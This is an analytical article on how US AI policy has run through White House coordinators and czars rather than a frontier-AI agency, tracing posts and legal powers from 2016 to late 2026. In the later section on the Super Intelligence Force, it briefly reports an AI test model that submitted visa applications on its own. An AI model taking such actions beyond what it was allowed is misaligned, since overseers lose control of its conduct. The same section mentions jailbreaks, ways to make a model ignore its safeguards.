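# White House AI coordinators and czars as substitutes for an accountable agency

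## What a White House coordinator can do, and what an agency can do

White House AI coordinators are officials on or near the president's staff who coordinate federal agencies' work on artificial intelligence. Some head offices that Congress created. Others are personal advisers to the president, and the press tends to call the best known of them "czars". The US government has run much of its AI policy through coordinators since 2016, and it has never set up a single agency in charge of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. Whether coordinators can substitute for such an agency depends first on what each of them can legally do.

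On April 7, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability it thought too dangerous for public release. It gave the model to about 50 partners so that they could strengthen their defenses first, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. Before the announcement, Anthropic had briefed the Commerce Department, other senior officials and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026). On April 17, Boak and O'Brien (2026), in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, reported that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, planned to sound out Anthropic's CEO about the model. When Anthropic wanted to give roughly 70 more organizations access, administration officials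 said they opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*.

All of this depended on goodwill. If Anthropic had refused to talk, or had simply released the model, Wiles could not have demanded a test or delayed the release. She would not have answered for the outcome either if criminals had used the model. A chief of staff can ask, warn, or take the matter to the president, but she has no power of her own to give a company an order.

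Two months later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who did claim such a power, signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its newer Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no way to admit only US citizens, so it shut the models off worldwide. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. Lutnick could write that letter because he runs a department with powers under an act of Congress. Representative Liccardo's office (2026) named the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the legal basis in a letter to Lutnick six days after he signed his.

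### The White House offices

Most of the people the press calls AI czars belong to the president's personal staff, the White House Office. The U.S. Code section *Assistance and services for the President* lets the president hire these aides "without regard to any other provision of law" on federal employment and assign their duties as he chooses. The Senate does not confirm them. Congress funds the White House Office as a whole, so a czar has a salary and perhaps a few assistants, but no program budget.

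White House aides' lack of authority over departments is deliberate. In 1937 a committee advising Franklin Roosevelt recommended giving him a handful of aides with "no power to make decisions or issue instructions in their own right", and his 1939 order denied them authority over anyone in a department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Debate Over Selected Presidential Assistants and Advisors* (2014). Their position had not changed much by 2009, when a witness told the Senate Homeland Security Committee that the president alone appoints his White House policy czars and that they are ultimately responsible only to him. The Wilson Center's *Policy Czars Fuel White House Power Surge* reports that Barack Obama's White House counsel defended the czars that year, writing that their role was to advise and coordinate.

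A president usually cannot delegate his own legal powers to a czar. DeBacker (2021), in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*, points to the general delegation statute, which lets the president pass his functions to the heads of departments and agencies and to Senate-confirmed officials, but not to ordinary White House advisers.

Some czars hold an even more limited appointment. Congressional Research Service's *Advising the President* distinguishes full-time employees from outsiders with a formal temporary role, and both from the informal confidants whom every president consults. Many of the temporary ones are special government employees, a status that confers no authority. They may work no more than 130 days in any 365, and they face looser ethics rules, which allow a private employer to keep paying them. David Sacks, the venture investor who became Donald Trump's AI and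 crypto czar in 2025, served on these terms while remaining a partner at his fund. A letter that Senator Warren's office (2025) published that September asked him how many days he had worked and described AI and crypto as industries he regulated, though he had no legal power to regulate either.

The National Security Council (NSC) has firmer legal footing. Congress created it in 1947 as the president's forum for security policy and funds its staff through a separate line in the yearly spending bills, though many of those staff are on loan from departments. The national security adviser, who runs the staff, does not need a Senate vote. The staff works mainly through meetings. Under an earlier presidential memorandum, which Justia reproduces, NSC staff chaired the interagency committees that coordinated how departments carried out the president's decisions. DeBacker groups the NSC with the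 White House Office as a body that only advises and assists.

The 1976 act that created the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) describes the director's primary function as giving advice, as quoted in Sargent and Shea's *The President's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2012). The Senate confirms the director and up to four associate directors under the U.S. Code's *Director; Associate Directors*. OSTP has its own small appropriation, but it commands no other agency. In 2025 it led the writing of the administration's AI Action Plan and took on overseeing it, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The plan's items are recommendations, however, and the money and legal powers to carry them out belong to bodies such as the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department.

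Congress created the National AI Initiative Office (NAIIO) within OSTP in a defense act that took effect in January 2021. The OSTP director picks its head, with no Senate vote. Its modest duties under the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* are to support two committees, do public outreach, serve as a point of contact for outsiders, and help spread good practice among agencies. They do not include testing AI models or stopping them. Other agencies provide part of the office's staff, and the act requires OSTP to estimate the office's funding each year, with an agreed summary of what each agency will contribute. The initiative expires ten years after it began.

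That same defense act created the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which looks more like an agency than any of the other offices. The Senate confirms its director, he can hire his own staff, and Congress gives the office its own appropriation. The U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director* lets him issue "rules and regulations". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described the post as having "authority to implement and encourage action". DeBacker reads the statute more narrowly and seems to be right. The rules can only serve the director's existing duties, which amount to advising, reviewing and coordinating. A separate clause leaves every department's authority unchanged. If an agency ignores his plan for responding to a cyberattack, the director can do little more than report this to the president.

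Unlike a czar, he was confirmed by the Senate, so the president can delegate legal powers to him. The same is true of the director of OSTP.

Advisory committees, which are made up of outsiders, have the least direct role in decisions. Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee by statute to advise the president and NAIIO, while presidents establish the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) by executive order. Members need no Senate confirmation to serve on these committees, which rely on a host office for staff and money.

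The newest arrangement doesn't fit neatly into any of these types. On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using the administration's official term for AI. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would head it. Trump did not say what powers it would have (*Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, The News International, 2026), and an announcement can't create any. But both leaders run bodies that Congress has given powers, so the force may be able to act through them in ways a lone adviser can't, on matters covered by intelligence law or the FTC's authority over competition and consumer protection.

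### What an agency has

Congress creates an agency by statute, defines its duties, and funds it. The president nominates its head, and the Senate confirms the nominee. Within the limits of its statute, a regulatory agency can write rules that bind private companies, usually after publishing a draft and taking comments. It can demand records, send inspectors, and fine companies that disobey. A company can challenge the agency in court, and the agency loses if it has exceeded the authority Congress gave it. Few agencies have all of these powers in full, and none has them over frontier AI in general.

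In June 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent Anthropic an "is informed" notice. The bureau uses these notices to tell a single company, privately and in writing, that it now needs a license for something, without first issuing a draft rule or taking public comment. In July Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review beforehand and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). An agency with its own legal power can therefore act without White House coordination, though Kessler did at least have to explain the decision to Congress.

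The letter also shows how far an agency's power depends on the exact words of its statute. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in listed countries, yet restricted every foreign national in the world. A more serious problem is the word "release". Giving technology to a foreigner on US soil counts as an export only if the company releases the technology itself, but someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer without ever seeing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) or its code. Under the bureau's own 2016 rule, potential access alone is not a release.

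Commerce would likely reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review doubts this argument would work, because the same regulations don't treat handing over ordinary compiled software as this kind of export, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but Anthropic did not. Anyone who sues starts at a disadvantage because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which courts review agencies' actions.

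Even if all those doubts were resolved in Commerce's favor, export law would still be poorly suited to this job because it deals with what reaches foreigners. It would largely not cover a dangerous model that only Americans could use.

An office inside a department doesn't automatically have the department's powers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, which the government renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) sits in the Commerce Department and tests frontier models. The department founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it a new name and new instructions in June 2025. According to the House Science Committee, its tasks include evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, which it does under voluntary agreements with the companies. A bill that the committee passed in 2024 would have authorized a similar center.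 Until Congress enacts such a law, the center depends on the secretary's instructions and can test only what companies choose to show it.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

If Congress hasn't acted, the president can fill only part of the gap with an executive order, which is a written instruction to the executive branch. An order can direct how the executive branch uses powers Congress has already granted, but it can't create new ones.

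Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), commands agencies but only invites AI companies to cooperate. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to have the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issue binding directives on cyber defense, which civilian agencies must obey because a statute already gives CISA that power over them. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's signals-intelligence and code-breaking agency, uses a classified benchmark to decide which AI models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they pass it to other trusted partners, but the law doesn't require them to.

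The order's section on frontier models ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing of new models. This limits only how that section can be interpreted and leaves other statutes alone, which is why Commerce could impose a license requirement on Anthropic ten days later without contradicting it. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* interprets the text more broadly, as forbidding the "FDA for AI" that some officials had earlier talked of, named after the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a drug before anyone can sell it. The closing provisions limit the order further. They leave untouched the powers that other laws give to agencies, make the order depend on Congress for money, and create no right that anyone could enforce in court.

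An order also lasts only as long as a president wants it to. Joe Biden's order of October 30, 2023, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), went further than Trump's in using compulsion. It used the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defense, to have Commerce demand reports from companies training the largest models. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. He issued his own AI order three days later and built on it in December with the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Agencies can also rescind their rules, as the Commerce bureau did in May 2025 with its Biden-era rule on AI exports. But an agency's statute and powers survive a change of president, and the next head can write a new rule.

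### The tools a coordinator has

Coordinators can't give agencies orders, so they rely on influence, which comes mainly from access to the president. DeBacker thinks the cyber director's influence depends on the director's relationship with the president and on politics, whatever the statute says. The president can fire most agency heads, so ignoring a coordinator is risky for them mainly when the president is known to agree with the coordinator.

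Coordinators can also convene meetings, and companies tend to attend. In April 2026, Vice President JD Vance and the Treasury secretary questioned technology CEOs about the security of their models, although Vance's office had no formal AI task. Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in government, reports this in its guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*

Drafting may be one of a White House coordinator's most important powers, because whoever writes the president's orders decides which agency gets the work. Horizon reports that ONCD, with a few dozen staff, led much of the drafting of the June order, and that the finished text calls for consulting ONCD at nearly every step. Commerce's standards agency, which houses CAISI, got only a consulting role, although CAISI already had agreements with the developers and experience testing their models. Horizon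 also reports that Sacks, who had by then left the czar's job and was co-chairing PCAST, intervened to delay an earlier version of the order. Sacks had considerable influence for someone with no legal power over the order, and outsiders cannot easily see influence of this kind.

Clearance works similarly, because an official who must review a document before it goes out can delay or rewrite it. A security memorandum accompanying the June order gave the national security adviser this kind of review over several documents, including a joint strategy on AI security.

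Coordinators also try to influence agency budgets through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that puts together the president's budget request. OMB has far more leverage over agencies than any AI adviser. OSTP helps OMB review research spending across the government, and the interagency committee that NAIIO supports proposes a joint AI budget to it. ONCD tells agencies whether their budget proposals fit the national cyber strategy, but it can't make them change a figure. OMB and the president settle the request, and Congress decides what to fund.

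### Six tests for owning a risk

An organization owns a risk, rather than only coordinating work on it, when it is the named body that must deal with the risk and has the means to do so. The six tests below are a working definition for this comparison, not a legal standard.

1. **A mandate in law.** Has Congress given this body the job, in words that a president can't rewrite alone?
2. **Power to compel.** Can it make a company hand over information, submit to a test or hold back a release, and punish a refusal?
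3. **Its own staff and money.** An office that lives on borrowed people can lose them whenever their home agency wants them back.
4. **Continuity.** Do the body, its records and its skills survive a resignation or an election?
5. **Answerability to Congress, courts and the public.** Can a committee make its head testify, can a judge overturn its decisions, and can citizens find out what it did?
6. **A named person who bears responsibility.** If a model that the government knew about does serious damage, there should be somebody whose job it was to prevent that.

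The table applies the first three to the legal forms, with Commerce's export-control bureau and CAISSI added for comparison.

| Body | Mandate in law | Power to compel | Own staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal White House staff, including most czars | None for the subject; duties are up to the president | None | A share of the White House Office's funds |
| Special government employee | None; it is an employment status | None | None |
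| NSC staff | 1947 act, for security policy in general | None | Own appropriation; many staff on loan |
| OSTP | 1976 act, to advise on science and technology | None, unless the president delegates some | Own small appropriation |
| NAIIO | Act in force since 2021, for support and outreach; expires in 2031 | None | Through OSTP and other agencies; some staff on loan |
| ONCD | Act of 2021, to advise and coordinate on cybersecurity | None, unless the president delegates some | Yes |
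| Advisory committees | An act or an order, to advise | None | Host office provides support |
| Commerce's export-control bureau | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Yes, over exports | Yes |
| CAISSI | None of its own | None; voluntary agreements | Within Commerce's standards agency |

Delegating powers gives a president the most room to strengthen a coordinator without Congress. DeBacker's examples concern cybersecurity but apply easily to AI. Emergency economic powers would let the cyber director require companies to report foreign cyberattacks, and the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from private firms. A president could delegate either power to a Senate-confirmed coordinator with a signature, and that president or the next could revoke it the same way.

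## Who has run AI policy from the White House since 2016

### Obama's science office

AI first became a White House subject in its own right in 2016, Barack Obama's last full year in office, starting in OSTP. The office's director was John Holdren, a physicist whom the Senate had confirmed in 2009. The 1976 act established his post as director, but he was also an assistant to the president, a role he held solely by Obama's choice.

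Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, led the work day to day as deputy US chief technology officer, a staff post inside OSTP. In May 2016 he announced four public workshops, one of them on safety and control, and a new interagency subcommittee on machine learning and AI. The subcommittee belonged to the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), through which OSTP brings together the agencies' science officials. Bill Clinton created the council by executive order in 1993.

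That October the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, with 23 recommendations. The report concluded that the prospect of a superintelligent general AI should have little effect on current policy. It did recommend that the subcommittee watch for technical milestones and warn senior officials when one was near. It also asked companies to keep the government informed of their progress, but they were not required to do so. A companion plan for federal research made the safety and security of AI systems one of seven priorities. In December the president's economic advisers and OSTP published a study of automation and jobs.

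This level of government involvement was reasonable for the AI systems of 2016. The year's main achievement in AI was a program that beat a champion at Go, and no company was selling an AI system that could hack into a bank.

### Kratsios and the Select Committee

Holdren stepped down in January 2017, and Donald Trump left the directorship empty for nearly two years, until the Senate confirmed the meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier in January 2019. In the meantime, Michael Kratsios, who had worked for the investor Peter Thiel, led the office's technology work as deputy chief technology officer, a post that did not require Senate confirmation.

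In May 2018 the White House invited technology companies to a summit and announced a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which was also an NSTC body. Its members were the government's most senior research officials, including the heads of the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The committee was to advise the White House on research priorities, improve coordination between agencies, and look for partnerships with industry and universities. Its duties did not include addressing the dangers of advanced AI, and Kratsios told the companies at the summit that the administration would not try to solve problems that didn't exist.

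Trump's first executive order on AI, in February 2019, made the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence responsible for coordinating the American AI Initiative. The order directed agencies to favor AI in their research budgets and OMB to write guidance for regulators. OMB issued that guidance in November 2020, warning agencies against rules that would needlessly hold AI back.

In August 2019 the Senate confirmed Kratsios as chief technology officer, one of OSTP's associate directorships. The following July Trump also made him acting undersecretary of defense for research and engineering. He held both jobs for half a year, but the White House job came with almost no money, so he could fund work only through the Pentagon job, which had a budget of billions.

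### The National AI Initiative Office

Congress created NAIIO so that some of this work would outlast a presidency. The act establishing it was part of a defense bill that Congress passed on January 1, 2021, over a Trump veto that had nothing to do with AI. The White House opened the office on January 12, eight days before Joe Biden became president. Lynne Parker, a roboticist who was already a deputy chief technology officer, became its first director.

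Parker stayed on under Biden until August 2022, although the holders of most White House AI posts have left with the president who chose them. In 2021 the office launched a public website, AI.gov. Parker also co-chaired a task force, required by the same law, that planned a shared pool of computing power for academic researchers. Her successors, Wade Shen and then Deirdre Mulligan, each ran NAIIO while also serving as a deputy chief technology officer. Parker, too, had other work while running the office.

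NAIIO has had little visible role since Trump returned to office. OSTP's February 2025 request for public ideas for the AI Action Plan went out through a different support office, the one that coordinates federal research on networking and computing. AI.gov reopened that July as the plan's website. In June 2026 Horizon listed the chief of staff, ONCD, OSTP, the NSC, the vice president's office, OMB and a few outside advisers as the parts of the White House with at least a somewhat prominent role in AI security. The list did not include NAIIO.

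The law still requires the office, and it may well continue the committee support and outreach that the law describes. But Congress left it to the OSTP director to decide how much the office matters, and the office's history suggests that writing a coordinator into statute is not enough to keep it relevant.

### Biden's several centers

Under Biden the work was spread across more places. He gave the OSTP director a seat in the Cabinet, but the office then had three leaders in two years. Eric Lander resigned in February 2022 over his treatment of staff, the sociologist Alondra Nelson filled in, and the Senate confirmed Arati Prabhakar that September. OSTP's main AI product was the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in October 2022. It dealt with discrimination, privacy and automated decisions about people. It had no legal force and did not focus on frontier models.

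A new NSC directorate for technology and national security, which Tarun Chhabra ran from January 2021, handled the security side. A president can create or close such a directorate without asking Congress. Jason Matheny, who later became head of the RAND Corporation, held posts at both the NSC and OSTP until 2022, linking the two. The directorate's staff worked on the October 2022 limits on selling advanced chips to China, probably the most important measure for frontier AI in those years. The Commerce Department issued the limits because only it had the power to.

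After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the lead on AI policy moved to the chief of staff's office. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, took charge, and Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown scholar who had worked at OSTP and the NSC, became the White House special adviser on AI. Both were on the president's personal staff. In July 2023 the White House got voluntary promises from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to have their models undergo outside security testing before release.

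Biden's executive order of October 2023 then created the White House AI Council, chaired by whoever held Reed's post. Its more than two dozen members included most of the Cabinet, the national security adviser and the directors of OSTP and National Intelligence. The council was to coordinate how agencies developed and carried out AI policy, including the order's long list of tasks.

The council was the closest the White House had come to having a single body that settled AI policy, and its chair worked near the president. But the order's one compulsory demand on frontier developers was that they send training reports to Commerce. A year later, Biden's national security memorandum on AI also gave testing to Commerce and made the AI Safety Institute the developers' main contact in government. Reed and Buchanan could assign work to agencies and press them to do it. The council lost its legal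 basis when Trump revoked the order, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

### Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios

Trump had named David Sacks his "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024, before taking office. Sacks's formal title was special adviser, and he served as a special government employee, with ethics waivers for some of his investments. An order of January 23, 2025 gave Sacks, the president's science adviser and the national security adviser 180 days to write an AI action plan. It also required them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI.

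Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, joined OSTP as senior policy adviser on AI, a staff appointment with no Senate vote. Kratsios returned as OSTP director, and the House Science Committee dates his confirmation to March 25, 2025. He is also an assistant to the president, and Holdren held both posts too.

The Action Plan was published in July 2025 under the names of Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. OSTP had received more than 10,000 public comments on it. Most of its 90-odd recommended actions concerned building faster, with fewer rules, more data centers and more exports. A smaller part dealt with the risks of frontier models, directing CAISI to evaluate them for threats to national security and calling for research into how models work internally and how to keep them under control. Constantin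 (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, credits Krishnan with shaping the plan.

The White House lost its largest legislative fight that same summer. According to a chronology by the law firm Goodwin (2026), the administration failed to get Congress to put a moratorium on AI regulation into its big budget act. In December, Trump ordered Sacks and Kratsios to draft a proposal for Congress to override state AI laws.

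Meanwhile, Kratsios's science portfolio grew. The Energy Department carries out the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to research, and Kratsios coordinates it. The agencies he coordinates include the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the Commerce Department's standards agency, according to the White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025).

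Under Biden, the NSC was where departments worked out security questions about AI. Its role shrank in Trump's second term. In April 2025 Trump fired David Feith, who ran the NSC's technology directorate. In late May, three weeks after Rubio took over the staff, the White House put more than 100 NSC employees on leave in a single afternoon. Horizon found that the NSC's cyber staff had reportedly not been central to drafting the June 2026 order, and that the order gives the NSC no role.

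### 2026: a chief of staff in charge

Some of that security work moved to ONCD. Sean Cairncross, whom the Senate confirmed as national cyber director in August 2025, told an industry audience in February 2026 that his office was writing a security framework for AI, according to Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026).

Sacks's czar post ended in March 2026, and Trump named no successor. Sacks became co-chair of PCAST. Krishnan announced in early June that he would also leave, and he left at the end of that month to start his own AI policy institution. South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026), a Reuters report, noted that he was leaving while Trump was considering having the government take stakes in AI companies. By summer, Kratsios was the only one of the three still on the White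 House staff.

Susie Wiles, the chief of staff and a campaign strategist by trade, filled the gap, although AI was not part of her job description. The gap mattered because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only weeks after Sacks stepped down. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls her the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the eight months before she left the job, coordinating the departments and agencies that handled parts of AI policy. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (June 2026) describes a smaller role. It reports that she was not usually involved in day-to-day AI policy, but that she listened to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to banks and helped get the White House and Anthropic talking again. The two accounts are compatible if Wiles decided who handled what and left the substance to others,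 as chiefs of staff usually do.

The chief of staff's influence shows up in the June order. According to Horizon, she reportedly pushed for its voluntary approach. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that the order also gives her a specific role in designating covered frontier models. This was the first time the chief of staff had a written part in deciding which AI models the government should look at.

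The other main influence on AI policy was Treasury Secretary Bessent, who is not a White House aide but runs a department with its own statutes and money. He called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos. Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to him, though he did not oversee AI testing. The June order had Treasury lead a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. CSIS doubted that Treasury was the right department for this, since most of the government's cyber expertise is elsewhere.

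Bessent might have become czar as well, but Clark (2026) reported on the conservative site RedState on September 25 that Trump had turned the idea down and was still looking. By then the job had been empty for six months.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, days after AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, Trump gave the job to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) and *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) both use the informal title "AI czar". Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had led national intelligence only since the summer. He carries out his new role through the Super Intelligence Force, which he chairs.

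Three other officials lead the Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, undersecretary for research and engineering at the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Michael holds the post Kratsios filled in 2020. The group reports to Trump and the chief of staff, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). Vice President Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump also promised that the group would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

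All four leaders are Senate-confirmed officials, so Trump could delegate legal powers to them, which he could not do with Sacks. The force is based only on a presidential announcement and a charter. Each leader also has another major job, and Clayton's is coordinating all of US intelligence.

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on October 15, at its first official meeting. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Counted from that day, the period would end on February 12, 2027. DiMolfetta describes the end product as a report on AI's risks and opportunities.

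Much of the analysis will come from outside the force. At the same meeting it commissioned a study from PCAST covering three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other "dual-use" applications (those with both civilian and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability". The third is closest to the question of who is accountable when a frontier model goes wrong. Sacks co-chairs PCAST, so the last czar will help write the advice the new one relies on. Its members include Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that frontier AI runs on, and the venture investor Marc Andreessen. Both know the industry very well and have a large financial stake in what the study recommends.

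The leaders divided the rest of the work. Clayton and Cairncross took charge of a working group on the September accord. Michael is to build an early-warning system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) to the government, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One of the force's first cases was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

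Stan adds that, by the White House's account, the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. It is therefore unclear what refusing to tolerate late notification would mean in practice. In 2016, Obama's advisers also asked companies to keep the government informed, and that request was also voluntary. The rank of the people asking and the seriousness of the incidents have changed since then.

The people around Clayton changed within weeks. Stephen Miller replaced Wiles as chief of staff on November 9 (Whisnant, 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). Cairncross was out by November 20, and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting cyber director (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). The June order gives a role to whoever is chief of staff, so that role passed to Miller.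 No one automatically inherited the informal job of keeping the agencies in line on AI, and The Information described the White House as moving to fill a "void".

| Post | Holder | Dates | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSTP director | John Holdren | 2009 to January 2017 | 1976 act; Senate-confirmed |
| Deputy chief technology officer | Ed Felten | 2015 to January 2017 | OSTP staff post |
| Deputy, then chief technology officer | Michael Kratsios | 2017 to January 2021 | OSTP staff post; Senate-confirmed from August 2019 |
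| Select Committee on AI | Senior research officials | From May 2018 | NSTC charter; 2019 executive order |
| OSTP director | Kelvin Droegemeier | January 2019 to January 2021 | 1976 act; Senate-confirmed |
| NAIIO director | Lynne Parker, then Wade Shen and Deirdre Mulligan | From January 2021 | Act in force since 2021; OSTP director appoints |
| OSTP director | Eric Lander, Alondra Nelson (acting), Arati Prabhakar | 2021 to January 2025 | 1976 act; Lander and Prabhakar Senate-confirmed |
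| NSC senior director for technology | Tarun Chhabra | 2021 to January 2025 | NSC staff post |
| Special adviser on AI | Ben Buchanan | 2023 to January 2025 | White House staff post |
| Chair, White House AI Council | Bruce Reed | October 2023 to January 2025 | Executive order, since revoked |
| AI and crypto czar | David Sacks | January 2025 to March 2026 | Special government employee |
| Senior policy adviser on AI | Sriram Krishnan | 2025 to June 2026 | Staff appointment at OSTP |
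| OSTP director | Michael Kratsios | Since March 2025 | 1976 act; Senate-confirmed |
| National cyber director | Sean Cairncross, then Kirsten Davies (acting) | Cairncross August 2025 to November 2026; Davies since | Act of 2021; Senate-confirmed post |
| Chief of staff, as working AI coordinator | Susie Wiles | About March to November 2026 | White House staff post; named role in June 2026 order |
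| Chair, Super Intelligence Force | Jay Clayton | Since October 2026 | Presidential announcement and charter; Senate-confirmed as intelligence director |

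## The case that White House coordination is enough

Scott Kupor, one of the four leaders of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, defended its approach in an interview published two days after Trump announced the group. Kupor runs the federal personnel office and came to government from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that he denied the administration was neglecting AI policy. He said the worst course would be "to assume a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it that then has unintended consequences. He thought the group might recommend that different federal agencies each regulate a part of AI, but said it was too early to know.

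Kupor and other officials also believed that outside auditors could watch the companies, because audits reported directly to a company's board carry consequences under securities law comparable to those of government oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies had just signed a voluntary accord along these lines.

### Many agencies, one White House

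The administration set out its position on March 20, 2026, in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026), which Trump had told Sacks and Kratsios to draft. It asked Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely instead on industry-led standards and existing regulators that know their sectors. Sacks wanted a national AI law without a national AI regulator, and within a week he was predicting that Congress could pass a bipartisan bill in months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026).

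The argument starts with the many parts of government that AI affects. A hospital's diagnostic software and a bank's lending model raise different problems, and the officials who understand them work at different agencies. Existing law already covers many of these problems. The AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry, notes that the FTC has explained how its power over unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI, and that the FDA has issued guidance on AI in medical devices.

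The Action Plan spread its work too widely for any single agency to sensibly absorb. According to the House Science Committee's briefing for the January 2026 hearing where Kratsios testified, the Labor and Education departments were responsible for training, and the National Science Foundation and DARPA for research into how models work. Homeland Security and CAISI were to strengthen the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure, and the intelligence agencies were to collect information on foreign AI projects.

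These bodies disagree, and none can overrule another. The head of a new AI agency could not give orders to the Treasury or the Pentagon either. Only the president can settle such a dispute, and in practice his staff either settle it for him or bring it to him. Curi describes two camps in the administration. Bessent and Wiles had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael feared that new rules would slow development and reduce competition. Commerce sent its June license letter to Anthropic without interagency review, which shows what can happen when nobody coordinates the agencies.

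The argument for having coordinators is strong, and creating an agency would not remove the need for them. As AI Now points out, Congress would have to draw the new body's boundaries and either move duties out of existing agencies or arrange for them to work together. But coordinators could replace an agency only if existing agencies' combined powers covered the risk. Most of those powers apply to a particular product or use, such as a medical device or a misleading advertisement. A general-purpose model that can help someone attack a power grid does not fall within any one regulator's sector, and no agency has general power to require testing before a company releases it.

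### Kagan's defense of presidential control

The best theoretical support for the White House's position is *Presidential Administration* (Kagan 2001), a long defense of how Bill Clinton governed. Elena Kagan, a Democrat and now a Supreme Court justice, was a law professor who had recently worked on domestic policy for Clinton when she published it. She described how Clinton, facing a hostile Congress, used the agencies to carry out his policies on guns, tobacco and health care. His budget office reviewed their draft rules, as Ronald Reagan's had. He also sent agency heads formal public directives telling them what to do, and he announced the results as his own.

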